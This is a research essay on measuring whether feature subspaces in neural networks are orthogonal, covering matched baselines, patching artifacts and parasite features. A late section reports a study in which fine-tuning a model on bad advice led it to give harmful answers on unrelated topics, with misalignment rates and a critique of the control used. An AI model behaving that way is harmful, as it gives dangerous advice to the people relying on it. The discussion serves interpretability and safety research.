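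The same construction works for any number of feature subspaces, as long as they are linearly independent and the model reads each one without interference. It leaves the first subspace unchanged and keeps only the part of each later one that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The resulting blocks are orthogonal, and patching them gives perfectly concentrated effects whatever the angles between the original subspaces. Concentration is therefore evidence that the model reads different information separately, but not evidence about the angles between the original subspaces.

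NDM also requires low mutual information between blocks, which rules out some of these cuts. If "cat" and "happy" are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two coordinates in the example have a correlation of 0.51. Their mutual information is then about 0.08 per dimension, twice the threshold of 0.04 that worked best for GPT-2. But under the same assumptions, two feature subspaces would pass as separate even if all their principal angles were about 65 degrees. Low mutual information and concentrated effects together are some evidence against strong overlap, but they can't distinguish moderately tilted subspaces from perpendicular ones.

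Huang and Hahn acknowledge that they "assume strong orthogonality between meaningful subspaces" and suggest that this may be one reason some blocks were hard to interpret. Other studies build orthogonality into their methods. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* divides the residual stream into four perpendicular subspaces and describes this as a coordinate system for measurements, not a claim that the model has four modules. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, look for task information along principal components, which are perpendicular by definition. Editing three selected components changed all of Pythia-12B's answers on three tasks, compared with 10–25% for three control components. This is evidence that the selected components matter, but it doesn't show whether the model's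 own task directions are orthogonal.

Researchers have to identify the subspaces before they can measure the angles between them, as Shai and colleagues did with their five factors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports another case, in which a transformer used one subspace to represent which of its training tasks it was facing and another to handle unfamiliar tasks. The two subspaces became nearly orthogonal over the course of training, as the transformer developed the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. The network had the same number of dimensions throughout, so high dimension alone can't account for the change. The study suggests that training pushes information about unfamiliar tasks out of the first subspace because it would corrupt predictions on familiar ones.

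The model's weights also determine which subspaces of the residual stream each attention head reads from and writes to, so these don't have to be searched for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared these subspaces across the heads in one layer with a random baseline. The subspaces that heads read from tended to overlap slightly less than random ones, while the subspaces they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. The study describes both effects as very weak.

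### What a comparison with oblique cuts would test

A direct test of NDM's assumption would compare its cuts with *oblique* ones, whose subspaces can meet at any angle. We can't simply remove the constraint on R, because the matrix could then reduce every distance by shrinking the whole space. For a general invertible matrix W, the total correlation is

the sum of the entropies of the blocks of Wf − the entropy of f − log |det W|

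The last term cancels any gain from shrinking. It is zero for an orthogonal matrix, which is why NDM can ignore it.

Independent subspace analysis has a simpler solution. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* (Póczos, Szabó and colleagues) whitens the data first and then looks for a rotation. Orthogonal blocks in the whitened space usually correspond to non-orthogonal subspaces in the original space, so the search can use an orthogonal matrix without assuming that the original subspaces are orthogonal. It also groups coordinates by their mutual information, much as NDM merges blocks.

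One could therefore run NDM on whitened activations and transform the blocks back. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and let Rₛ and Rₜ be the rows of R for blocks s and t. The corresponding subspaces in the original space are orthogonal only if

RₛΣRₜᵀ = 0

Nothing in the search forces this to hold, so the angles become a result. If "cat" and "happy" were independent and not normally distributed, an ideal search would find them 53 degrees apart. (For normally distributed features, every rotation of whitened data gives independent blocks, so the search would have nothing to go on.)

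If the network's subspaces are orthogonal, the oblique search should find angles closer to 90 degrees than those between matched random subspaces. It should also do no better than ordinary NDM on patching tests that neither method was tuned on. These tests should measure side effects too. In the example, an oblique patch that removes "happy" moves the happy cat to (1, 0), where the value of "cat" is correctly 1, while the orthogonal patch gives 1.6. If oblique patches consistently caused fewer side effects in a real model, that would be good evidence against orthogonal subspaces.

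A poor result for the oblique search would be harder to interpret. Whitening magnifies directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise. It also distorts the angles between features that are correlated in the data, because a search for independent blocks can't represent that correlation. The SAE baseline doesn't provide the missing comparison because its blocks are orthogonal too. Huang and Hahn made them so by removing from each cluster's subspace any directions that earlier clusters had taken.

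No published study seems to have run this comparison on a language model. *NObSP* (2026) decomposes a network's output with oblique projections, but leaves transformers to future work. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It divides the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a center and a ten-dimensional subspace for variation around that center. These subspaces can't all be orthogonal to each other, because Llama's 4,096 dimensions have room for only 409 orthogonal subspaces of that size.

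The method outperformed SAEs at locating information through patching and beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks, so a decomposition can be useful without being orthogonal. But its regions group whole activations, whereas NDM splits each activation into blocks. A text about films and a text about medicine would normally fall in different regions, so overlap between those regions' subspaces causes little interference. Orthogonality would matter most for subspaces that are used together, as NDM's blocks for topic and position are on every token.

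## Angles measured against matched baselines

If a method forces its subspaces to be orthogonal, the angle between them is not evidence about the network. Several studies have instead found two subspaces separately, measured the angle between them and compared it with a baseline. These baselines include random directions, random directions that follow the data's covariance, shuffled labels and untrained networks. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

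### A chance level of 88.7 degrees

Language models sometimes pick the wrong option on a multiple-choice question even though a probe can identify the correct one from their activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, Park, Pyun and Jo trained two linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt. The "knowledge" probe predicts the correct option, and the "prediction" probe predicts the option the model will choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama was right 56.7% of the time and the knowledge probe was right 76.3% of the time.

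With four options, if we remove the part that raises all four scores equally, each probe's vectors span three dimensions. The average principal angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the early and middle layers and rose to nearly 90 degrees in the late ones. Park, Pyun and Jo conclude that the late layers carry the two kinds of information along distinct directions.

For their baseline, they drew 100 pairs of random subspaces of the same size, whose average angle was 88.7 degrees. The middle layers overlap more than these random subspaces, while the late layers overlap about as much. The baseline is only 1.3 degrees from exact orthogonality, so "nearly 90 degrees" is too imprecise to distinguish the two. Only about 1% of random pairs have a mean squared cosine below a quarter of the chance average, so a value that low would be notable, even though it would change the typical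 angle by less than a degree.

Overlap is therefore easier to establish than orthogonality. Overlap well above chance is informative because unrelated directions rarely produce it. Overlap at the chance level is ambiguous, because the subspaces may be randomly placed, exactly orthogonal, or overlapping in a way that noisy estimates hide. Overlap clearly below chance would be evidence that something keeps the subspaces apart.

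A second measurement shows that the two subspaces carried clearly related information, even though they were nearly orthogonal in the late layers. Park, Pyun and Jo projected the activations onto both subspaces and compared the results using *centered kernel alignment*, which is 0 if the projections are uncorrelated and 1 if they arrange the examples in the same way. It was 0.4 to 0.8 in the layers they chose for editing, compared with at most about 0.2 when one of the subspaces was random.

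This is possible because correlation depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the activations as well as on the angle. The readings b₁ · f and b₂ · f have covariance b₁ᵀΣb₂. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if Σ has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), their readings have a correlation of 0.8. Some correlation is also unavoidable here, since the correct option and the chosen one are the same whenever the model is right.

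Across eight benchmarks, the angle was larger where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, but the Qwen correlation was not statistically significant. Part of this relationship is probably built in, because if the knowledge probe and the model almost always agree, the two probes have learned nearly the same classification and we would expect their vectors to be similar.

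### Overlap between tasks

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found overlap that is easier to interpret. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. For each task, they looked for one subspace that carries the starting value, one that carries the amount to add and one that carries the answer.

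They found each subspace by training it to work in patching experiments. For example, replacing the part of the activation for "two months after April" that lies in the starting-month subspace with the corresponding part from "six months after October" should make the model answer "December", two months after October. At layer 18, this edit worked on 93% of new prompt pairs with an eight-dimensional subspace.

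Feucht and colleagues then compared the subspaces for the same variable in different tasks, such as the answer subspaces for months and weekdays. They measured overlap as the average cosine of the principal angles and used 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, such pairs should have an average cosine of about 0.05. The overlap between answer subspaces was far above the baseline around layers 16 to 20, and the subspaces for the starting value and the amount to add also overlapped across tasks. These comparisons don't test whether *different* variables, such as the starting month and the number of months to add, occupy separate subspaces.

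The baseline is also too low in one respect. To stabilize training, Feucht and colleagues started each subspace inside the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. If two tasks shared 100 such components, random 16-dimensional subspaces within them would have a mean squared cosine of 16/100, or 0.16, before training, which is about 40 times the value for the full space.

Patching between tasks provides better evidence that the overlap matters. When Feucht and colleagues patched the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks. In the other direction, patching "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. These patches produced the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting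 answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model therefore seems to reuse one addition mechanism, and a decomposition that gave each task its own orthogonal subspace would hide this.

### Overlap between layers

Subspaces can also overlap across layers. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on a large share of tokens, although SAE latents are supposed to activate rarely. Some of these *dense* latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter.

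Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by each layer's dense latents, those active on more than 20% of tokens, and calculated the median principal angle between the subspaces for every pair of layers. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed from both. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents from each layer, and the median angles were near 90 degrees.

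This control makes it unlikely that all SAE latents share a few directions, but it doesn't show that non-dense features change direction between layers. The dictionaries have about 16,000 latents, so two random selections of 100 would have about 0.6 features in common on average, even if every feature appeared in both layers. The dense subspaces include every latent above the cutoff, so they probably contain many of the same features. A fairer control would match non-dense latents by meaning.

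Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a median principal angle of about 80 degrees, so a measured median of 80 would be chance, and "near 90 degrees" is too vague to establish separation. A median of 89 degrees would be strong evidence that something keeps the non-dense latents apart.

In another experiment with a more closely matched baseline, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect the model's activations and are not just a product of SAE training.

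Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two latents to cover both directions of one line. A cosine near −1 between two latents can therefore result from the SAE's design rather than from two overlapping features in the model.

### Do SAE latents spread apart?

Miller and colleagues found that SAE latents overlapped most without a penalty. They compared penalty strengths with one another and not with random vectors, but the chance level can be calculated. Their dictionary has 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of that size, the smallest possible average squared overlap is only 3.5% below the average for random directions. If a penalty lowers the average across the whole dictionary by more than 3.5%, the latents must have overlapped more than random ones without the penalty.

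Miller and colleagues inserted each SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it on math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. They also swapped the latent for one man's name with the latent for another in 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty.

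The benefit was less consistent for the rest of the answer. The share of the original text that survived the swap, in order, was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The experiment shows that a model can work with a more orthogonal dictionary after fine-tuning, but not that the original model's features were more orthogonal than its SAE suggested.

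Which latents overlap is also far from random. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, first by which ones were active in the same stretches of text and then by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The two groupings matched much better than chance. For example, latents for code and mathematics tended to be active together and to point in similar directions.

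Li and colleagues used a separate baseline for each of two tests. In the first, they shuffled the labels of the geometric groups, and the real match was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. In the second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, and it outperformed classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results leave almost no doubt that the pattern exists, but they don't measure how strong it is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance.

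The pattern may be compatible with the 2022 toy model, even though features that were active together became more orthogonal there. Li and colleagues counted two latents as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same 256 tokens. A latent for brackets and one for variable names could both be active in every program but never on the same token. Their directions could then overlap without causing interference between them within a token.

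The latents are also unevenly spread at the largest scale. The eigenvalues of their covariance follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. A matched baseline would therefore need random directions with the same uneven spread.

### What superposition leaves out

The simplest account of superposition is that features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. Each feature is subject to some interference, and it doesn't matter which other features cause it. This account leaves out how features are arranged relative to each other. If every feature were still activated by the same inputs but had a new random direction, the typical overlap in a wide network would stay small, but the days of the week would no longer lie in order around a circle, and code features would no longer be close to mathematics features. If later layers rely on either arrangement, the scrambled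 network would perform worse, even though a description based only on features and near-orthogonality would be the same for both networks.

Adding a full table of the dot products between features would complete the description of their layout, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole space, but would not explain it. The experiments by Prieto and colleagues offer part of an explanation by showing how related words come to overlap when this helps a network reconstruct them. Some of the layout may still come from word statistics, and the model may not use it. Near-orthogonality could then accurately describe most pairs of features but miss the overlapping pairs that give the layout its structure.

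### Training compared with no training

Another kind of baseline is an untrained network. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this baseline for 12 types of image network in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They showed the networks 18,000 images of black and white dots, varying the total number of dots (from 1 to 30) and the proportion that were white. To find the subspace for number, they averaged the activations over different proportions and took the top one or two principal components. They found the subspace for proportion in the same way, then measured the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces.

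Training on photographs widened this angle in all 12 types, although the training didn't require counting. Training alone isn't enough to widen it, since a network trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels had a smaller angle than an untrained one. Angles were also wider in networks trained without labels and in networks trained on structured computer-generated patterns.

This comparison isolates the effect of training, but it doesn't show that the subspaces end up close to orthogonal. In one trained network, DenseNet121, the angle between the number and proportion subspaces was still below 15 degrees. Training had moved them apart, but they remained much more aligned than two random planes in that network's 1,024 dimensions, which would typically have a smallest angle of about 87 degrees.

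Cho and colleagues also tested whether the angle matters. In the activations of trained networks, they changed it by up to 15 degrees in either direction while keeping the overlap between responses to different images nearly constant. Linear probes retrained on the edited activations were about as accurate as before. But when they removed the proportion subspace, the number probe lost less accuracy at wider angles, and the reverse also held. Both results match the "cat" and "happy" example, where the probes worked despite the overlap but projecting out one feature also removed part of the other.

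The same distinction appears between differently trained versions of AlexNet, an early image network:

| Training | Exact number of dots identified | Increase in average error after removing the proportion subspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 3.2 dots |
| Labeled photographs | 29.2% | 2.0 dots |
| Photographs without labels (SimCLR) | 21.4% | 1.1 dots |
| Computer-generated patterns | 20.1% | 0.7 dots |

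The last two networks were no better than the untrained one at identifying the number of dots, but their number readings depended much less on the proportion subspace. However, removing the number subspace harmed the proportion reading slightly more in the network trained on labeled photographs than in the untrained one.

### Random subspaces that follow the data

Neuroscientists have developed a baseline that accounts for activity varying more in some directions than in others. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used it in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Many neurons are active during both the wait and the reach, even though the arm stays still during the wait. If preparation and movement use orthogonal subspaces, preparatory activity could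 build up without driving the muscles.

Their procedure has five main steps:

1. Average the neurons' firing rates for each type of reach, and calculate one covariance matrix for preparation and another for movement.
2. Take the top ten principal components of the preparatory activity as the preparatory subspace.
3. Calculate how much of the movement variance lies in this subspace, and divide by the most that any ten dimensions could capture. This *alignment index* is 0 if the subspace contains none of the movement activity and 1 if it contains as much as possible.
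4. Draw random subspaces that favor the directions in which the neurons' activity varies most.
5. Calculate the alignment for many random draws, and check where the real value falls.

The fourth step is what distinguishes this baseline from the usual one. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the recorded activity as a whole, with its eigenvectors in the columns of U and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of S. Fill a matrix G, with one row per neuron and ten columns, with independent normal random numbers. Then calculate

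V = orth(U S^(1/2) G)

where "orth" turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length one. Before that last operation, each column is a random vector with covariance Σ. Directions with a lot of variance are therefore more likely to appear in V, and directions without variance never do. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the method reduces to the ordinary baseline.

Suppose there are 200 neurons, but their activity varies in only 20 dimensions, by the same amount in each. Two ordinary random ten-dimensional subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 10/200, or 0.05. With the covariance-matched method, the average is 10/20, or 0.5. A measured value of 0.05 would equal the ordinary baseline but be far below the covariance-matched one.

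In the monkeys, the alignment between the preparatory and movement subspaces was lower than the matched baseline, which is positive evidence of separation. Models of the motor cortex at the time had predicted that the two subspaces would overlap. Despite the separation, preparatory activity was systematically related to the movement activity that followed.

The matched baseline has the same circularity that complicated the results for Shai and colleagues' five factors. If preparation and movement each used ten random dimensions out of 200, the baseline would be 0.5 and their overlap about 0.05, so the test would report separation even though nothing had pushed the subspaces apart. For language models, researchers could reduce this problem by estimating Σ from a broad sample of ordinary text, not just from the two tasks being compared.

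### Which baseline suits which claim

The ordinary baseline assumes that a network could use all its dimensions equally, and it usually gives a low chance level of overlap. Two subspaces can exceed that level just because both favor the directions with the most variance, so a claim of meaningful overlap is most convincing if the overlap also exceeds the covariance-matched baseline, which is higher. Because it is easier for overlap to fall below this higher baseline, a claim of separation is most convincing if the overlap is below the ordinary baseline too.

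Even the middle-layer overlap in the multiple-choice study might not pass the stricter test. An angle of 70 degrees has a squared cosine of 0.12, which is the mean for random three-dimensional subspaces confined to about 26 dimensions. Oskin's small transformers had effective dimensions of about 10 in their middle layers. Whether chance could explain the overlap in Llama depends on its effective dimension and on how closely the probe vectors follow the activation covariance. In the arithmetic study, by contrast, patching between tasks supports the shared mechanism regardless of the baseline.

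Subspace overlap below the ordinary baseline is rare outside small artificial networks. Huang and Hahn's toy model showed it clearly. In a language model, the closest result so far is the very weak effect that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found in the subspaces attention heads read from.

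## Orthogonal directions with shared effects

Even if a search found subspaces closer to orthogonal than chance would make them, changing the information in one could still affect what the model does with the rest. Later layers can combine information from different subspaces, as the French past-tense unit did. They can also give orthogonal changes the same effect. For example, if later layers use only the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, −1). The two vectors are orthogonal, but both raise the first coordinate by 1 and differ only in the second, which has no effect.

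Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the scores by Jv. The vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 form the *null space* of J, and adding any of them to v leaves its effect unchanged. Unless v is orthogonal to the whole null space, some v₀ in it makes v + v₀ orthogonal to v.

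Their experiments support this less strongly than the algebra does. They built steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length one changed the trait scores by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. But in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with any direction that affects the trait, so we would expect a small effect even if J had no null space. They also compared each steering vector with the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors would also score alike if neither changed the trait much, so similar scores are evidence of a shared effect only where both vectors move the score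 away from its unsteered value.

Changes along orthogonal directions can also interact in nonlinear layers. Suppose a later unit outputs the larger of two coordinates, both initially zero. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or both raises the output to 1, so the effect of each change depends on whether the other has been made. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) concludes that orthogonality alone does not imply independence under intervention. It proposes a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected in later layers too.

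### More than 800 vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found a striking case in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The starting point was a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in computer code when added to the activations at layer 8. The researcher searched for other vectors with the same effect:

1. Run the model on one prompt with the original vector added at layer 8, and record the average activation at layer 16.
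2. Use gradient descent to find a new layer-8 vector that produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After each step of the descent, project out the original vector and every vector found so far, so that the new one is orthogonal to them all.
4. Add the new vector to the list and repeat.

The search returned 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. More than 800 of them made the model write code, usually in Python, including on prompts that the search had not used. Their length was about 20, much greater than the original vector's. When the researcher shortened some of them to length 7, they had no effect on the model's response.

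One of the researcher's hypotheses was that a model might store a common feature, such as code, redundantly in many orthogonal directions and use whichever one interferes least with the other active features. If so, rarer behaviors should have fewer directions. But a starting vector that made the model write science and mathematics problems also led to roughly 800 working vectors. The number of directions may therefore depend more on the network and the search than on how common a feature is.

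### One direction or many

Another possible explanation is that there is only one true "code" direction, and each of the 800 vectors has a small component along it, while the rest of the vector does almost nothing. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most one, so for 800 vectors they average at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A vector of length 20 with that cosine would have a component of only 0.7 along the true direction.

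This is unlikely to be the complete explanation. Cosines between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction. For a vector of length 20, that means a component above 0.7 along that direction. If a component of 0.7 were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also do so.

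Averaging the vectors is a more direct test. If only the component along one direction matters, the average of several working vectors should work as well as a typical one, because its component along that direction is the mean of theirs. The average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 4.5, and the averages did produce code once the researcher rescaled them to the length of the individual vectors. The total length therefore matters, which a purely linear effect of one direction does not explain.

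The rescaled averages are also evidence against the idea that each vector works through a different trigger, such as a different word that often appears in code. In a rescaled average of eight or more vectors, each vector has a length of about 7 or less, which was too short to produce the effect when the vectors were tested alone.

These results would fit a response that grows with the square of the added vector's length, equally in every direction of a large subspace. A vector of length 20 would produce a response of 400, and the average of 20 such orthogonal vectors would produce a response of 20. Rescaling the average to length 20 would restore the response to 400. A vector of length 7 would produce only 49, so the original vector, which worked at that length, would need a stronger response than the others. Because squaring removes the sign, this account predicts that subtracting the vectors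 should also produce code, which is easy to test.

The effects of the orthogonal vectors merge by layer 16. A commenter added the vectors at layer 8 while the model read the question "How do I feed the cat?" and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. Most of these activations had high cosine similarity, while those from random vectors had low similarity. The high similarity is partly built in, because the search had trained the vectors to match at layer 16. But the search used a different prompt, so the merging is not specific to one input. Angles measured only at layer 8 would therefore suggest hundreds of unrelated features, even though the layer 16 activations suggest something close to one.

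### When patching creates a pathway

Orthogonal directions with shared effects can also make subspace patching misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The third unit carries the value. The first is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could change the output but is always zero.

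An input of 1 gives hidden activations of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second input into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same output. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and projecting this difference onto the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction is orthogonal to the third unit, the only one that normally carries the value to the output, but patching along it activates the dormant second unit based on the difference in the disconnected first unit.

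In this small network, the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that one can rotate the hidden space so that (1, 1, 0) plays the role of the third unit. They argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to their examples from real models, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

One of these examples is the task in which GPT-2 Small works out that John gave the drink to Mary. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. These activations have 3,072 dimensions, but the layer's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. The table shows how much each patch reduced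 the correct name's lead over the other name:

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| All of the layer's hidden activations | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

The disconnected part has no effect by itself, yet removing it eliminates most of the learned direction's effect, as expected from the toy network. For comparison, a direction learned in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same check.

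### A part that exceeds the whole

It may seem odd that one direction can have a larger effect than the entire layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this with a simple sum. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the answer, meaning how fast it changes along each coordinate. Patching along a unit vector d adds (d · Δ)d to the activation, so to a first approximation the answer changes by

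(w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular unit vectors, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of replacing the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions have a negative combined effect. In the feed-forward layer of GPT-2, the learned direction's effect was 46.7% and the whole layer's was −8%, so the remaining directions would have a combined effect of about −55%.

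Suppose two activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the answer depends only on the second coordinate, with weights w = (0, 1). Replacing the whole activation doesn't change the answer. But patching only along the 45-degree line between the coordinate axes has an effect of 0.5, and patching only along the line orthogonal to it has an effect of −0.5. Each patch has an effect only because it leaves the component along the other line unchanged.

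Training a direction to have a large effect favors such combinations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing that entire activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole activation and no longer rewarded exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned effects at this point close to the whole-activation effect. They recommend using whole-activation patching, which involves no training, as a reference. By this standard, even the effect of the successful residual-stream direction for the names task was somewhat inflated, because replacing the whole residual stream reduced the lead by only 123.6%.

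A search that ignores the effect of a patch when it chooses subspaces, as Huang and Hahn's does, has no such incentive.

### Parasite features

A *parasite feature* is a false feature that a patching method creates by connecting one direction, which separates inputs, to an unrelated direction, which controls outputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that both directions can be active and useful in the model's normal operation. Such cases may be harder to rule out than the 2023 examples, which rely on a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

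For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second controls whether the verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). "The man" is at (−1, −1) and "The woman" is at (1, −1), since both take singular verbs. An ordinary patch from the woman to the man along the 45-degree line moves the activation for "The man" to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural.

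A more general linear map can read with one vector and write along another, much like a probe vector and a representation vector. If it reads with (1, 0.5) and writes along (0, 2), the woman's reading is 2 higher than the man's, so the patch adds (0, 4) and moves him to (−1, 3), where the verb is plural. This makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to set the verb's number, which no competent model of English should do.

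Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B. They applied a rotation and then a linear map on just two coordinates, and patching one of those coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction controls the output. The proof holds even if the two directions are orthogonal, so orthogonality doesn't stop a patch from connecting them.

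A parasite is harder to recognize when the false feature is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues trained a patch on Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control this carry. Patching in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The patch worked well, but removing the two-dimensional subspace barely affected the model's addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unmodified model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model may compensate for the loss, as they acknowledge, but the result is good evidence that it doesn't depend on this subspace to carry.

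They also moved activations to points throughout the learned plane and recorded the outputs. For both parasites, one diagonal of the plane separated the inputs and the other separated the outputs, and moving from one group of inputs to the other didn't cross the border between outputs. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does perform, the same direction could separate both inputs and outputs. This difference matters more than the right angle between the diagonals, because the learned map can change angles.

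The gender experiment could also serve as a control for other studies. Researchers could train the same kind of patch on a relation that the model cannot plausibly use, just as nonsense categories were used to test the geometry of word hierarchies. If the patch works as well there as on the real hypothesis, its success on the real one is little evidence for that hypothesis. The same problem could affect the oblique cuts that could test Huang and Hahn's assumption of orthogonality. Choosing these cuts by their patching effects could create parasites, so it would be safer to choose them from activations alone.

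### Removing a random subspace of equal rank

A more common control is to repeat an intervention on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this control with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to study why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Nadaf suspected that this happens through directions that represent what kind of person is writing.

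Nadaf found them by having the original model read identical answers after two kinds of instruction, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the activations gave a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers. Projecting these subspaces out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out random subspaces of equal rank at the same layers reduced it only to 27.5%.

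The random-subspace control rules out the possibility that removing any four dimensions prevents misalignment. But as Nadaf points out, it doesn't show whether the effect is specific to the directions removed or would result from removing other directions the model measurably uses. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space contains on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace contains much more, so removing it is a much larger intervention. The control would probably have had no effect even if removing any four heavily used directions prevented misalignment.

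Nadaf also used the same random subspace for every fine-tuning seed, so the repeated runs don't show how much random subspaces differ from one another.

After the intervention, the fine-tuned model's rate of reckless answers in its training domain also fell to zero, from 90.2%. Nadaf cautions that both rates come from the same alignment score, so a general rise in that score would lower both. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing the subspace affected only misalignment or also the model's ability to represent a character at all.

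### Matching how much the model uses a subspace

Nadaf names a *usage-matched* control as the missing comparison but did not run it. One could build it as follows:

1. Measure the average squared length of the part of the activations that lies in the persona subspace, at each of the three layers.
2. Draw random subspaces of the same rank that are orthogonal to the persona subspace and contain the same average squared length.
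3. Repeat the fine-tuning with each of these subspaces projected out, using many draws.

The second step resembles the covariance-matched baseline from neuroscience, but the control has to match the mean of the activations as well as their variation, because projection removes both. Keeping the control orthogonal to the persona subspace ensures that projecting it out doesn't remove part of that subspace.

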